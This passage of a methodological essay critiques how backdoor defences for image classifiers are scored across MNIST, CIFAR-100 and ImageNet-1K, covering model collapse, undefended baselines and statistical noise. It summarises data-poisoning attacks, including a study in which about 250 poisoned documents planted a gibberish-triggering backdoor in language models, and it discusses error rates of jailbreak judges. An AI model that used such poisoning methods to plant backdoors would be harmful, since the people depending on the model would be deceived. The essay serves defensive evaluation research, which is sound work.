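| Poisoning rate | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 69.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 33.3 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 100.0 | 0.1 |

The method ruined the model at every poisoning rate above zero. A reader who saw only the attack success rates would wrongly conclude that it stops light poisoning completely and fails against heavy poisoning. The rise from 0% to 100% probably reflects which class the ruined models happened to predict.

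Collapse can therefore raise or lower the mean absolute difference score. In the PDB example, the rates were 10% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-100. If the model collapses onto an ordinary class on ImageNet-1K, the average distance is 7.6 points, and the defence looks fairly consistent. If it collapses onto the attacker's class, the average distance is 37.3 points. I-BAU scored low on ImageNet-1K-style failures because its attack success stayed close to zero while its models stopped working. NAD's failures raised its score instead, so it looks inconsistent as well as useless.

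Requiring a minimum clean accuracy would remove the worst of these cases. For instance, a researcher could count an attack as stopped only if the model keeps most of the accuracy it had before the defence. Without such a requirement, Abad and colleagues had to check clean accuracy by hand to discover that their best scores were misleading.

Even that check can miss damage to part of a model. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of each class before and after a defence. In one of their tests on CIFAR-100, a method called D3 reduced attack success to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, an excellent result by the usual measures. But in each of three repetitions, gains on other classes hid a loss of between 24 and 26 points in the worst-affected class.

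Damage to a few classes is harder to spot on datasets with more classes. Song and colleagues show that, when classes are the same size, a drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by that drop divided by the number of classes. A defence that made a model misclassify every image of one class would lower overall accuracy by about 10 points on MNIST but only 0.1 points on ImageNet-1K, which would be easy to miss. Metasift's 71.1% rules out a general collapse, but not complete failure on a few classes.

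### Do harder datasets always defeat defences?

Abad and colleagues report that defences performed worse on harder datasets. Clean accuracy after defence fell sharply from MNIST to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K, and methods that succeeded on MNIST often failed on ImageNet-1K. Wu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, using a measure that combines the fall in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy. Most defences scored much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

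The decline is a tendency with clear exceptions. Metasift did far better on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-100. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for models that many participants train together without a central server, reports a larger exception. The IBA attack got past every defence on CIFAR-10, the field's most popular test dataset, with success rates above 67%. On GTSRB, which has more than four times as many classes, six of the same defences kept its success rate below 10% when the participants had similar data.

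These exceptions are a reason not to treat the score as a measure of how well a defence copes with difficult data, because a defence that improves on harder data gets the same penalty as one that fails on it.

### The authors' conclusions and later work

Based on the scores, Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers design defences that depend less on their hyperparameters, and that they tune and validate them on several datasets. The results support the second recommendation, but the first goes beyond what the experiment tested. The experiment changed the datasets and never the hyperparameters, so it could not distinguish a badly chosen setting from a method that fails at any setting. Abad and colleagues concede that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are.

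They also note that they tested only image models and left journals out of their survey. They say readers could still call their selection of defences, 15 by the count they use there, cherry-picked, given how many they had surveyed. The computing time required was part of the reason they didn't test more. The study used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, mostly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

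An outsider would need the result of every run to recalculate the scores or to try a different rule for missing results. The November 2025 paper says all results are in a repository, but according to a footnote, the code and additional results will be released only after acceptance.

Papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that researchers have taken up the survey's criticisms more than its score. Song and colleagues cite the survey for the differences it documents in protocols, metrics and hyperparameter selection, and propose their own measures of the damage to individual classes. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a new defence and compares it with ten others, including NAD, CBD and PDB. Its main results are on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with ImageNet-1K experiments in an appendix, and it still uses clean accuracy and attack success as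 its two measures.

*BackDFL* reports the lowest accuracy and the highest attack success for each defence on each dataset instead of summarising its results in a single score. This takes up more room, but a reader can see at once which dataset a defence fails on and whether the model still works.

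## Is the attack equally strong on every dataset?

The attack is often much stronger on one dataset than on another, so a model with no defence can get a high mean absolute difference score. Abad and colleagues report undefended attack success, the attack success rate without a defence, for every attack, model and dataset. Putting these figures into the formula gives the score of a defence that does nothing.

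### The score of doing nothing

The table does this for the ResNet-18 model. The attack success rates are percentages, and the last column is the score for that attack alone.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.91 | 97.41 | 79.66 | 8.4 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 51.24 | 84.67 | 18.3 |
| WaNet | 56.41 | 47.87 | 49.01 | 3.5 |
| AdvDoor | 5.85 | 99.22 | 0.02 | 42.8 |
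| Narcissus | 0.07 | 83.96 | 0.72 | 37.1 |

AdvDoor almost always works on CIFAR-100 and almost never on the other two datasets, which gives it a score of 42.8, close to the maximum of 44.4. Even BadNets, the most reliable attack in the table, scores 8.4 because it is weaker on ImageNet-1K. With no defence, the average score over the five attacks is 22.0. The same average is 25.6 for DenseNet-121, 25.7 for VGG-19 and 15.8 for the vision transformer, so the average over all four models is also about 22.

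These figures are probably too low. The published rates appear to be averages over the poisoning rates, and averaging before taking distances can only reduce the score. (Narcissus may be an exception, since Abad and colleagues could not run it at the same rates on every dataset.)

A defence can easily score worse than this baseline while being far more useful than no defence. One that stops every BadNets attack on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but lets 20% through on ImageNet-1K scores 8.9, slightly worse than the 8.4 for an undefended model. A defence that halves the success of every attack on every dataset has the same relative effect everywhere, yet it scores 11.0 on ResNet-18, entirely because the attacks' own success varies across datasets.

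### Two ways to correct for the attack

One correction is to score the drop in attack success instead of the attack success that remains. If an attack succeeds 97% of the time without a defence and 10% with it, the drop is 87 points. A defence that does nothing then has a drop of zero on every dataset, so it correctly scores zero.

The other is to score the ratio of defended to undefended attack success. In the same example, the ratio is about 10%. The table applies both corrections to three invented defences on ResNet-18. Each cell gives the score against BadNets and then against AdvDoor.

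| Invented defence | Original score | Score of the drop | Score of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 8.4 / 42.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Halves every attack success rate | 4.2 / 21.4 | 4.2 / 21.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Stops every attack | 0 / 0 | 8.4 / 42.8 | 0 / 0 |

Scoring a defence by the drop in attack success penalises a perfect defence instead of a useless one. AdvDoor's undefended success rate on ImageNet-1K is only 0.02%, so a defence can reduce it by at most 0.02 points, while on CIFAR-100 it can reduce it by 99. The better a defence works, the more closely its drops follow the undefended rates, and the more inconsistent it looks.

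The ratio handles all three defences correctly, but it is misleading when the attack barely works even without a defence. If a defence left AdvDoor with a success rate of 0.1% on each dataset, it would be effective and perfectly consistent by any ordinary standard. But its ratios would be 1.7% on MNIST, 0.1% on CIFAR-100 and 500% on ImageNet-1K, so it would appear to have made the attack five times stronger on ImageNet-1K, and the ratio's score would be about 222 points. Because of rounding, the published 0.02% for ImageNet-1K could be anything from 0.015% to 0.025%, which puts the ratio there anywhere between 400% and 667%.

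Dividing by success rates as low as AdvDoor's 0.02% on ImageNet-1K or Narcissus's 0.07% on MNIST makes little sense in any case, because they probably reflect ordinary mistakes rather than a backdoor. ResNet-18 misclassifies about 36% of ImageNet-1K images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, about 0.04% of images would be assigned to the attacker's class by accident, which is more than AdvDoor's rate. The same estimate for MNIST is about 0.12%, which is also above Narcissus's rate.

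Researchers already use a measure with the first of these weaknesses. Wu and colleagues rate defences with the formula

$$\text{rating} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{drop in attack success}) - \max(0,\ \text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

where both drops are fractions between 0 and 1. Doing nothing earns 0.5. A defence that stopped AdvDoor completely on ResNet-18, with no loss of clean accuracy, would earn 0.996 on CIFAR-100, 0.529 on MNIST and 0.500 on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, then, the rating cannot distinguish a perfect defence from none. It also ignores any increase in attack success, so a defence whose collapsed model always gives the attacker's class loses points only for its clean accuracy.

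This affects how to read published comparisons. Wu and colleagues gave most defences low ratings on Tiny ImageNet, but weaker attacks there would lower the ratings even if the defences worked as well as on other datasets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same rating as a "comparable single number summary". Its best method averages 0.97 overall but only 0.70 when the attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the data, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of detection at that poisoning rate. But if the undefended attacks succeeded only 40% of the time at that rate, a perfect defence would also get 0.70. Readers need to see the undefended attack success rate alongside the rating to tell the two explanations apart.

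### Leaving out attacks that fail

Another option is to drop the experiments in which the attack did not work, as Abad and colleagues did with some of their results. The score then depends heavily on the rule for leaving results out, as it does with runs that crash.

The strictest rule keeps an attack only if it works on every dataset. That removes AdvDoor and Narcissus, and the score for doing nothing on ResNet-18 falls from 22.0 to 10.1. The score is still not zero, and it now depends heavily on the model, ranging from 5.4 for the vision transformer to 19.3 for VGG-19. A looser rule removes only an attack's results on the datasets where it fails. AdvDoor would then have a single result, on CIFAR-100. A single result always equals its own mean, so AdvDoor, the most dataset-dependent attack in the study, would count as perfectly consistent, and the score for doing nothing would fall to about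 6.

Someone also has to choose the success rate at which an attack counts as working. With a threshold of 50%, Blended on CIFAR-100 would pass on ResNet-18 (51.24%) and fail on DenseNet-121 (49.62%), although the two results are nearly identical. WaNet on ResNet-18 would pass only on MNIST, even though it is the steadiest of the five attacks. Its success rates of around 50% may also be averages over some poisoning rates at which it nearly always works and others at which it rarely does. If so, it would make sense to exclude only the poisoning rates at which it rarely works.

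Under the strict rule, the remaining scores are comparable but describe an easier problem. Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to stop, would no longer count. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026; ASR means "attack success rate") points out that researchers usually test attacks under conditions where the trigger works strongly, and that this habit has influenced how they design and evaluate defences. Excluding weak attacks reinforces the habit, and would also leave out attackers who deliberately accept a modest success rate to avoid detection.

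### Why the same settings can produce different attacks

Most settings in a backdoor attack mean something different when the dataset changes, so comparing datasets "under the same experimental settings", as Abad and colleagues do, may not be fair.

The poisoning rate is a percentage of the dataset, so the same rate means more poisoned images in a larger dataset. Even the lowest rate in the study, 0.5%, amounts to about 6,400 images in ImageNet-1K, more than twice as many as a 5% rate gives in MNIST (3,000) or CIFAR-100 (2,500).

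Experiments on language models provide good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. In a second experiment, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack had similar success whenever models had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

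If image classifiers behaved in the same way, an equal poisoning rate would make the attack much stronger on ImageNet-1K, where the attacker plants about 25 times as many images as on CIFAR-100. But BadNets succeeds 80% of the time on ImageNet-1K and 97% on CIFAR-100. Matching the number of poisoned images instead of the rate might therefore widen the gap. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the kind, so we can't infer from their result how many photographs are equivalent to 600 handwritten digits.

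**The same poisoning rate changes the attacker's class by very different amounts.** When an attacker relabels a share $p$ of the training data, and the dataset has $k$ classes of equal size, the share of the attacker's class that carries the trigger is roughly

$$\frac{p}{p + 1/k}$$

At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned images make up 9% of the target class on MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 91% on ImageNet-1K. A defence that searches each class for a small group of unusual images is therefore reasonable on MNIST, but on ImageNet-1K the small group in the target class would be the genuine images.

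Narcissus can poison only images already in the attacker's target class. Poisoning 1% of the training set takes up that whole class on CIFAR-100 but only a tenth of it on MNIST, which may help explain why the attack succeeds 84% of the time on CIFAR-100 and almost never on MNIST. On ImageNet-1K, the class has too few images to reach even the lowest poisoning rate in the study.

**A trigger of fixed size covers a larger share of a small image than of a large one.** A patch three pixels wide takes up about 11% of the width of an MNIST digit, 9% of a CIFAR-100 picture and 1.3% of a photograph scaled to 224 pixels across. The November 2025 paper does not give the size of its BadNets patch. In a 2023 study of trigger design, Abad and colleagues set the patch as a percentage of the image's width, which keeps its share the same across image sizes, and found that small changes in that percentage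 had large effects. In one setting, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the width raised attack success against a ResNet model from 40% to over 90%.

Even patches of the same relative size worked differently across datasets in that study. Patches in the corners could work well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but mostly failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the middle of the image was the best place. Small patches in the middle were usually ineffective on the two simpler datasets. The researchers suggest this is because objects are centred in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but often are not in Tiny ImageNet. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image also barely changes the image, because the background is already black. These results come from pre-trained models with most of their layers frozen. The researchers concluded that backdoors work better when more of the model can change, so the failures on Tiny ImageNet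 may be less severe in ordinary training.

**Chance success depends on the number of classes.** In the 2023 study, failed attacks typically had success rates of about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but around 0% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. This is probably because the researchers added the trigger to every test image, including those already in the attacker's class. With ten classes of equal size, a model that ignores the trigger and classifies images correctly will put about a tenth of the test images in the attacker's class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* avoids this by counting only images from other classes. The 2025 paper must have done something similar for its undefended results, since Narcissus could not otherwise have scored 0.07% on MNIST.

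This precaution does not help if the model is guessing, because a random guess still picks the attacker's class 10% of the time on MNIST, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. A defence that reduced every model to guessing would therefore get different attack success rates on the three datasets and a small positive score. Wu and colleagues also found that the more classes a dataset had, the less often a model classified a triggered image correctly after the attack had failed. On Tiny ImageNet, a failed attack is therefore more likely to result in a different mistake, which the attack success rate does not count.

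One response is to vary the attack's settings across datasets so that its strength stays the same. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which studies backdoors in language models, does something similar. With 200 poisoned training examples, or 1% of the data, attack success was 56.2% in one scenario and over 92% in two others. Because success varied so much at low poisoning rates, the researchers chose a separate rate for each task and used it for every scenario within that task.

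For image datasets, this would mean adjusting the poisoning rate until the attack succeeded, say, 95% of the time on each dataset without a defence. That would remove most of the baseline score, but it would also change the defence's task, because many defences respond to the poisoning rate itself. Wu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, attack success after most filtering defences rose with the poisoning rate. After four defences that fine-tune the model on clean data, including NAD, attack success first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased. In one of these cases, the model's accuracy on the clean fine-tuning images was 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 92% at 10%. The researchers think that fine-tuning changes a model more when it has more left to learn about the clean images, and so removes more of the backdoor. This effect and the absence of Narcissus at 5% might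 explain part of NAD's improvement on CIFAR-100 between the 1% and 5% rates. A researcher can therefore equalise the attack's strength or its poisoning rate across datasets, but usually not both.

### When are two attack success rates comparable?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, address this question for attacks on language models. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among all patients of that kind. To define the probability, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the attacker draws on, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Two measured rates can support a conclusion about safety if the underlying probabilities are worth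 comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and the rates are valid measurements of those probabilities.

Their medical example of the first condition is a trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. No sample size would make that comparison valid, because the two numbers measure different things. They found the same flaw in a published comparison of jailbreaks. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a competitor, but it used 392 attempts at each request for its own method and only one for the competitor. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

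Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that using the same procedure does not guarantee a valid comparison and is not always needed for one. For example, running the same benchmark on two versions of a system is misleading if the developers trained the newer version on the benchmark's questions. And somebody measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different tests for English and French, even though the definition of toxic speech should be the same for both.

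They were writing about comparisons between systems and between attack methods, so applying their argument to image datasets extends it. The closest case they discuss is a comparison between kinds of harm. A study may find that a model complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, but nobody has checked that the two sets of requests are equally difficult, and one may be much harder than the other. They accept such a comparison if each set represents the requests that real users make, because the difference then describes what happens in use, though it still would not show that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

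The requirement for conceptual coherence applies well here. MNIST and ImageNet-1K contain different images, and a researcher also has to train a separate model on each, with a different number of poisoned images and a trigger of different relative size. A researcher could reasonably ask how often an attacker succeeds when controlling 1% of the data or when able to plant 500 images, but the two questions need different experiments. The argument about identical procedures also applies, and it favours choosing poisoning rates separately for each dataset if the question is about an attacker of a given strength.

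Chouldechova and colleagues' distinction between describing results and evaluating a system also helps explain the problem with the score. The score correctly describes how much attack success varied in these experiments. But Abad and colleagues introduce it to quantify "the adaptability of a defense across datasets", which is an evaluation of the defence. The baseline score with no defence is 22, which shows that the numbers alone cannot support that evaluation.

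### Errors in deciding whether an attack succeeded

The second condition, valid measurement, can fail even if the attacks are truly equal. For language models, somebody or something has to decide whether each response counts as a success, and most studies use an automated judge, often another language model. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is on average

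$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

In their example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.6 for the second. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, against 90% and 30% on the second. The second system looks considerably less safe only because most of the judge's mistakes on it are failures counted as successes.

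The same algebra applies if the two systems are replaced with two datasets, so a defence could look inconsistent because the judge makes different mistakes on different kinds of text. The paper does not discuss what the formula implies for the mean absolute difference score. If the judge is imperfect but has the same error rates on every dataset, the difference between any two measured rates is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so the score shrinks by that factor and every defence looks more consistent than it is.

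The size of this effect depends on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failures as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. Mu's results imply that JADES identified about 92% of real successes on the second dataset, so it would shrink a score to 88% of its true value. The JailbreakBench judge identified about 75% of real successes and wrongly counted about 12% of failures as successes, which would shrink the score to 64%. Switching from JADES to this judge would therefore make an unchanged defence look over a quarter more consistent.

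False positives matter most when a defence works well. If the true success rate is 5%, the JailbreakBench judge would measure about 15%, with most of the counted successes being false positives, and JADES would measure about 8%.

Image backdoors do not need a judge of this kind, because a program can check whether the model's answer is the attacker's class. This check counts every real success, but it also counts cases where the model would have chosen that class without the trigger. The chance of the model doing this is the false positive rate in the formula. It is close to zero for an accurate model, 10% for one that guesses at random on MNIST, and 100% for a collapsed model that always gives the attacker's class.

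*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reduces this error by counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the researchers added the trigger. This filter removes about 1% of the images for ResNet-18 on MNIST and over a third on ImageNet-1K, so the remaining ImageNet-1K images are a more selected group. But the filter would handle collapsed models well if researchers also excluded images from the attacker's class. A model that assigns every image to that class classifies no other image correctly, so no inputs would remain to test, and the attack success rate would be undefined instead of 100%.

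## How much of the variation could be chance?

Chance could produce most of a low or moderate mean absolute difference score, but it cannot explain the largest gaps Abad and colleagues found between datasets. Results vary by chance because researchers test each model on a limited number of images, training involves random choices, and three datasets are a tiny sample of those a user might have.

### The number of test images

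A model would have a slightly different attack success rate on another set of test images. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ triggered test images, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest when $p$ is 50%, where it is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images. All three datasets have at least that many held-out images, so it is negligible beside gaps of 20 or 40 points. It would matter in a test with only 100 inputs, where it can reach 5 points.

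This calculation treats the trained model as fixed. Retraining would produce a different model, and its attack success rate could differ by far more than half a point.

### Differences between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. The attacker may choose the images to poison at random, and many defences make random choices of their own. Abad and colleagues tested the effect of this randomness in one setting, running each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half. They show the spread in a chart but do not give numbers for it.

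A defender can usually measure clean accuracy but not attack success, so a run that left the backdoor in place would look much like one that removed it.

The defences probably caused most of these fluctuations, because the success of BadNets varies little between runs when there is no defence. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports that the undefended attack's success on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.5 points over five random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). That test used 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5%, but Abad and colleagues used only 250 in their repeated runs, so the attack's success may have varied more there.

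Other attacks vary much more. In the same test on CIFAR-10, the success rate of WaNet, which bends the image slightly, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% depending on the seed. If a researcher got 63.6% on one dataset and 99.8% on two others, the score would be 16.1, even if the attack was equally strong on all three. In Abad and colleagues' undefended results on MNIST, WaNet reaches 56% on ResNet-18 and 54% on the vision transformer, but over 99% on the other two architectures. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell whether the architecture or chance caused the difference.

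*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes similar instability in models that several organisations train together, each holding different information about the same cases. Some attacks succeed or fail depending on the random seed, or work after one pass through the data and fail after the next. An attack can therefore look successful only because training stopped after a pass where it worked.

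Defences also differ in how much randomness they add. *TARE* (2026) measures how much a defence harms a model by also running it on a "twin" that was never poisoned, and tests whether another clean model could replace the twin. Over eleven seeds, the typical error from this substitution was between 0.12 and 0.68 for NAD and three other methods, but between 1.58 and 6.79 for a group including I-BAU and Anti-Backdoor Learning. *TARE* concludes that researchers must pool several seeds for the second group. These figures measure harm to the model, not attack success, but they suggest that a single run is less reliable for I-BAU than for NAD.

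Changing only the starting weights would miss much of the randomness. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the starting weights contributed much less variation than the split between training and test data. A new split changes both the training and test examples, so its effect can be much larger than the standard error above. The paper recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether another seed would lead to the same conclusion.

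### Why noise raises the score

Random differences between runs do not cancel out in the mean absolute difference score. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for measures of how unequally a model performs across groups of people, including the mean absolute deviation. Their proof also applies when the groups are datasets.

Suppose a defence has exactly the same true attack success rate on every dataset. Its score should be zero, but each run lands a little above or below the true rate, and a distance counts as positive in either direction. If the runs vary normally with standard deviation $s$, the expected score on $n$ datasets is

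$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The last factor accounts for each result being included in the mean, which brings the mean closer to that result. With three datasets, the expected score is about $0.65s$, so a standard deviation of 15 points between runs gives an expected score of nearly 10 even if the datasets make no difference.

The result is similar if runs are all-or-nothing. Suppose a defence has an equal chance of removing the backdoor completely or failing completely on all three datasets, with each run independent. One time in four, the three results agree and the score is zero. Otherwise, one differs from the other two and the score is 44.4, the maximum. The average score is 33.3, close to the 32.6 that the formula gives for a standard deviation of 50.

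Adding more experiments makes the score more precise, but its expected value is still too high. If each experiment contributes 9.8 points on average, the mean over 80 of them will be close to 9.8 rather than zero.

It does help to repeat each experiment and average the attack success rates on each dataset before measuring the distances, because runs above and below the true rate then cancel. With $r$ runs, the standard deviation of the average is $s/\sqrt{r}$, and the expected score shrinks by the same factor. The table gives the expected score for three datasets with no real difference between them.

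| Standard deviation between runs | One run | Average of 3 runs | Average of 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 15 points | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 30 points | 19.5 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

Averaging scores computed separately from each run would not have this effect, because ten scores that each have an expected value of 9.8 still average about 9.8.

The bias is smaller when true rates differ between datasets. True rates of 30, 40 and 80 give a score of 20, and with a standard deviation of 15 between runs the expected score is 21.2. Noise therefore raises the scores of consistent defences most. It can also put two defences in the wrong order. A defence with the same true rate on every dataset but random variation between runs would score about 9.8, worse than a steady defence whose results differ enough between datasets to score 8.

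Lum and colleagues recommend the variance instead, because a researcher can subtract the noise from it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{variance between datasets} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

For example, attack success rates of 20, 30 and 40 have a variance of 100. If each rate comes from a single run and the standard deviation between runs is 15, the correction subtracts 225 and leaves −125, so the rates differ less than expected from chance alone. If each rate is an average of ten runs, the correction subtracts only 22.5. The remaining variance of 77.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.8 points between datasets.

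Lum and colleagues set negative results to zero. Anyone averaging over many experiments should do this only to the final average, because setting individual negative results to zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it recognised high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected variance showed a clear disparity between groups, but the interval for the corrected variance included zero. Lum and colleagues also warn against the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, because resampling adds noise. In simulations with no real differences between groups, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even after the first correction. A second correction, for the resampling,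 solved this problem.

Some of the gaps in Abad and colleagues' results are too large for run-to-run noise to explain. At a poisoning rate of 20%, for example, Metasift's results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K differ by 67 points. Results between 0 and 100% cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the average of a dozen independent runs has a standard error of at most about 14 points. The CIFAR-100 figure should average about that many runs, since it covers several attacks and four architectures. The ImageNet-1K average is so low that its runs can hardly have varied, so it adds little error. The gap is therefore more than four times the largest plausible standard error.

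The case is less clear for CBD, whose gap between the same two datasets changed direction with the poisoning rate. If its runs were close to all-or-nothing, the standard error of each gap would be about 20 points, so chance could have produced much of the reversal.

### How much three datasets can reveal

A researcher can learn little about how a defence varies across datasets in general from only three datasets, even with perfect measurements. If the datasets were a random sample and the true rates followed a normal distribution, the researcher could calculate a 95% interval for the standard deviation among all datasets. The table gives the limits of this interval as multiples of the observed standard deviation, which is calculated using one less than the number of datasets as the divisor.

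| Number of datasets | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

Attack success rates of 12, 15 and 18 have a mean absolute difference score of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 18.9, so the defence could be very consistent or quite inconsistent on other datasets. For rates of 10, 20 and 60, the upper limit is 166 points, more than three times the highest standard deviation that attack success rates can have. Running 80 experiments on the same three datasets does not narrow these intervals, because it adds no datasets.

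In practice the uncertainty is harder to describe, because researchers choose benchmark datasets instead of sampling them at random. Datasets chosen to be very different, like Abad and colleagues' three, may vary more than a typical user's datasets. They may also miss kinds of data on which a defence behaves differently. Formulas that assume random sampling can't correct for either problem.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, separates a language model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error margins, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in the wider population. Likewise, a researcher describing a defence's performance on MNIST, CIFAR-100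 and ImageNet-1K needs to account only for noise in those three results. A researcher making a claim about other datasets also has to account for how few datasets were tested and how they were chosen.

### Separating the sources of variation

A variance-components model estimates how much of the variation comes from the dataset, the attack, the model architecture and chance. It is a kind of mixed-effects model, which treats some factors, such as the defences being compared, as fixed and others, such as training runs, as random draws from a larger population.

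The table below shows invented attack success rates for one defence, with two identical runs in each cell.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 10, 20 | 50, 60 |
| Attack B | 30, 40 | 30, 40 |

The overall average is 35. Dataset 1 averages 25 and dataset 2 averages 45, so the dataset lowers or raises a result by 10 points. Both attacks average 35, so neither is stronger overall. From these averages, we would expect 25 for attack A on dataset 1, but its two runs average 15. This 10-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the attack depends on the dataset. Identical runs also differ from their average by 5 points in either direction. The result of 10 in the first cell is therefore 35 (overall average) − 10 (dataset) − 10 (interaction) − 5 (difference between runs).

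The mean absolute difference score combines the dataset effect and the interaction. When the two runs are averaged, the datasets differ by 20 points under attack A and zero under attack B, which gives a score of 10. A defence with rates of 25 and 35 on the two datasets under both attacks would also score 10, although its results would depend only on the dataset.

A full model does the same with more factors, and it also allows for the noise that remains in each average, much as Lum and colleagues' correction does. A researcher studying several defences would include the undefended models, so that variation in an attack's strength does not count against the defences. The most relevant quantity is then the interaction between defence and dataset, which measures whether a defence does unusually badly on a dataset, given its overall performance and how hard that dataset is for every defence.

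Repeated runs are needed to separate chance from the most specific interactions. If the table had only one run per cell, nobody could tell how much of attack A's unusual result was noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, makes this point about single-run designs and therefore uses three runs.

Running every backdoor-defence experiment three times would take a lot of computing, since Abad and colleagues already needed so much for mostly single runs. Repeating only some experiments would take less, but the selection should include every dataset. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, stress that the effect of training noise can depend on the properties of the data, so the spread of results across runs on CIFAR-100 may be a poor guide to the spread on ImageNet-1K.

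Researchers have recently applied these models to several kinds of machine-learning evaluation. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event such as death. Its model gives each dataset its own baseline, so that a method does not look bad merely because researchers tested it on difficult data. NIST's *New Report* on the work of Keller and colleagues describes two sets of reasoning questions on which language models averaged about 83%. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, their results were more consistent on the set about tables than on the set about logical fallacies, but their results on the tables set varied more from one question to another.

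Such a model can also show how much repeated runs would help. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examines language models on programming problems. Lasting differences between problems accounted for between 59% and 95% of the variance in scores, and repeated runs can reduce only the remaining variance.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for this limit. They studied AI agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Their measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models is

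$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{V_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{V_R}{n_T n_S}}$$

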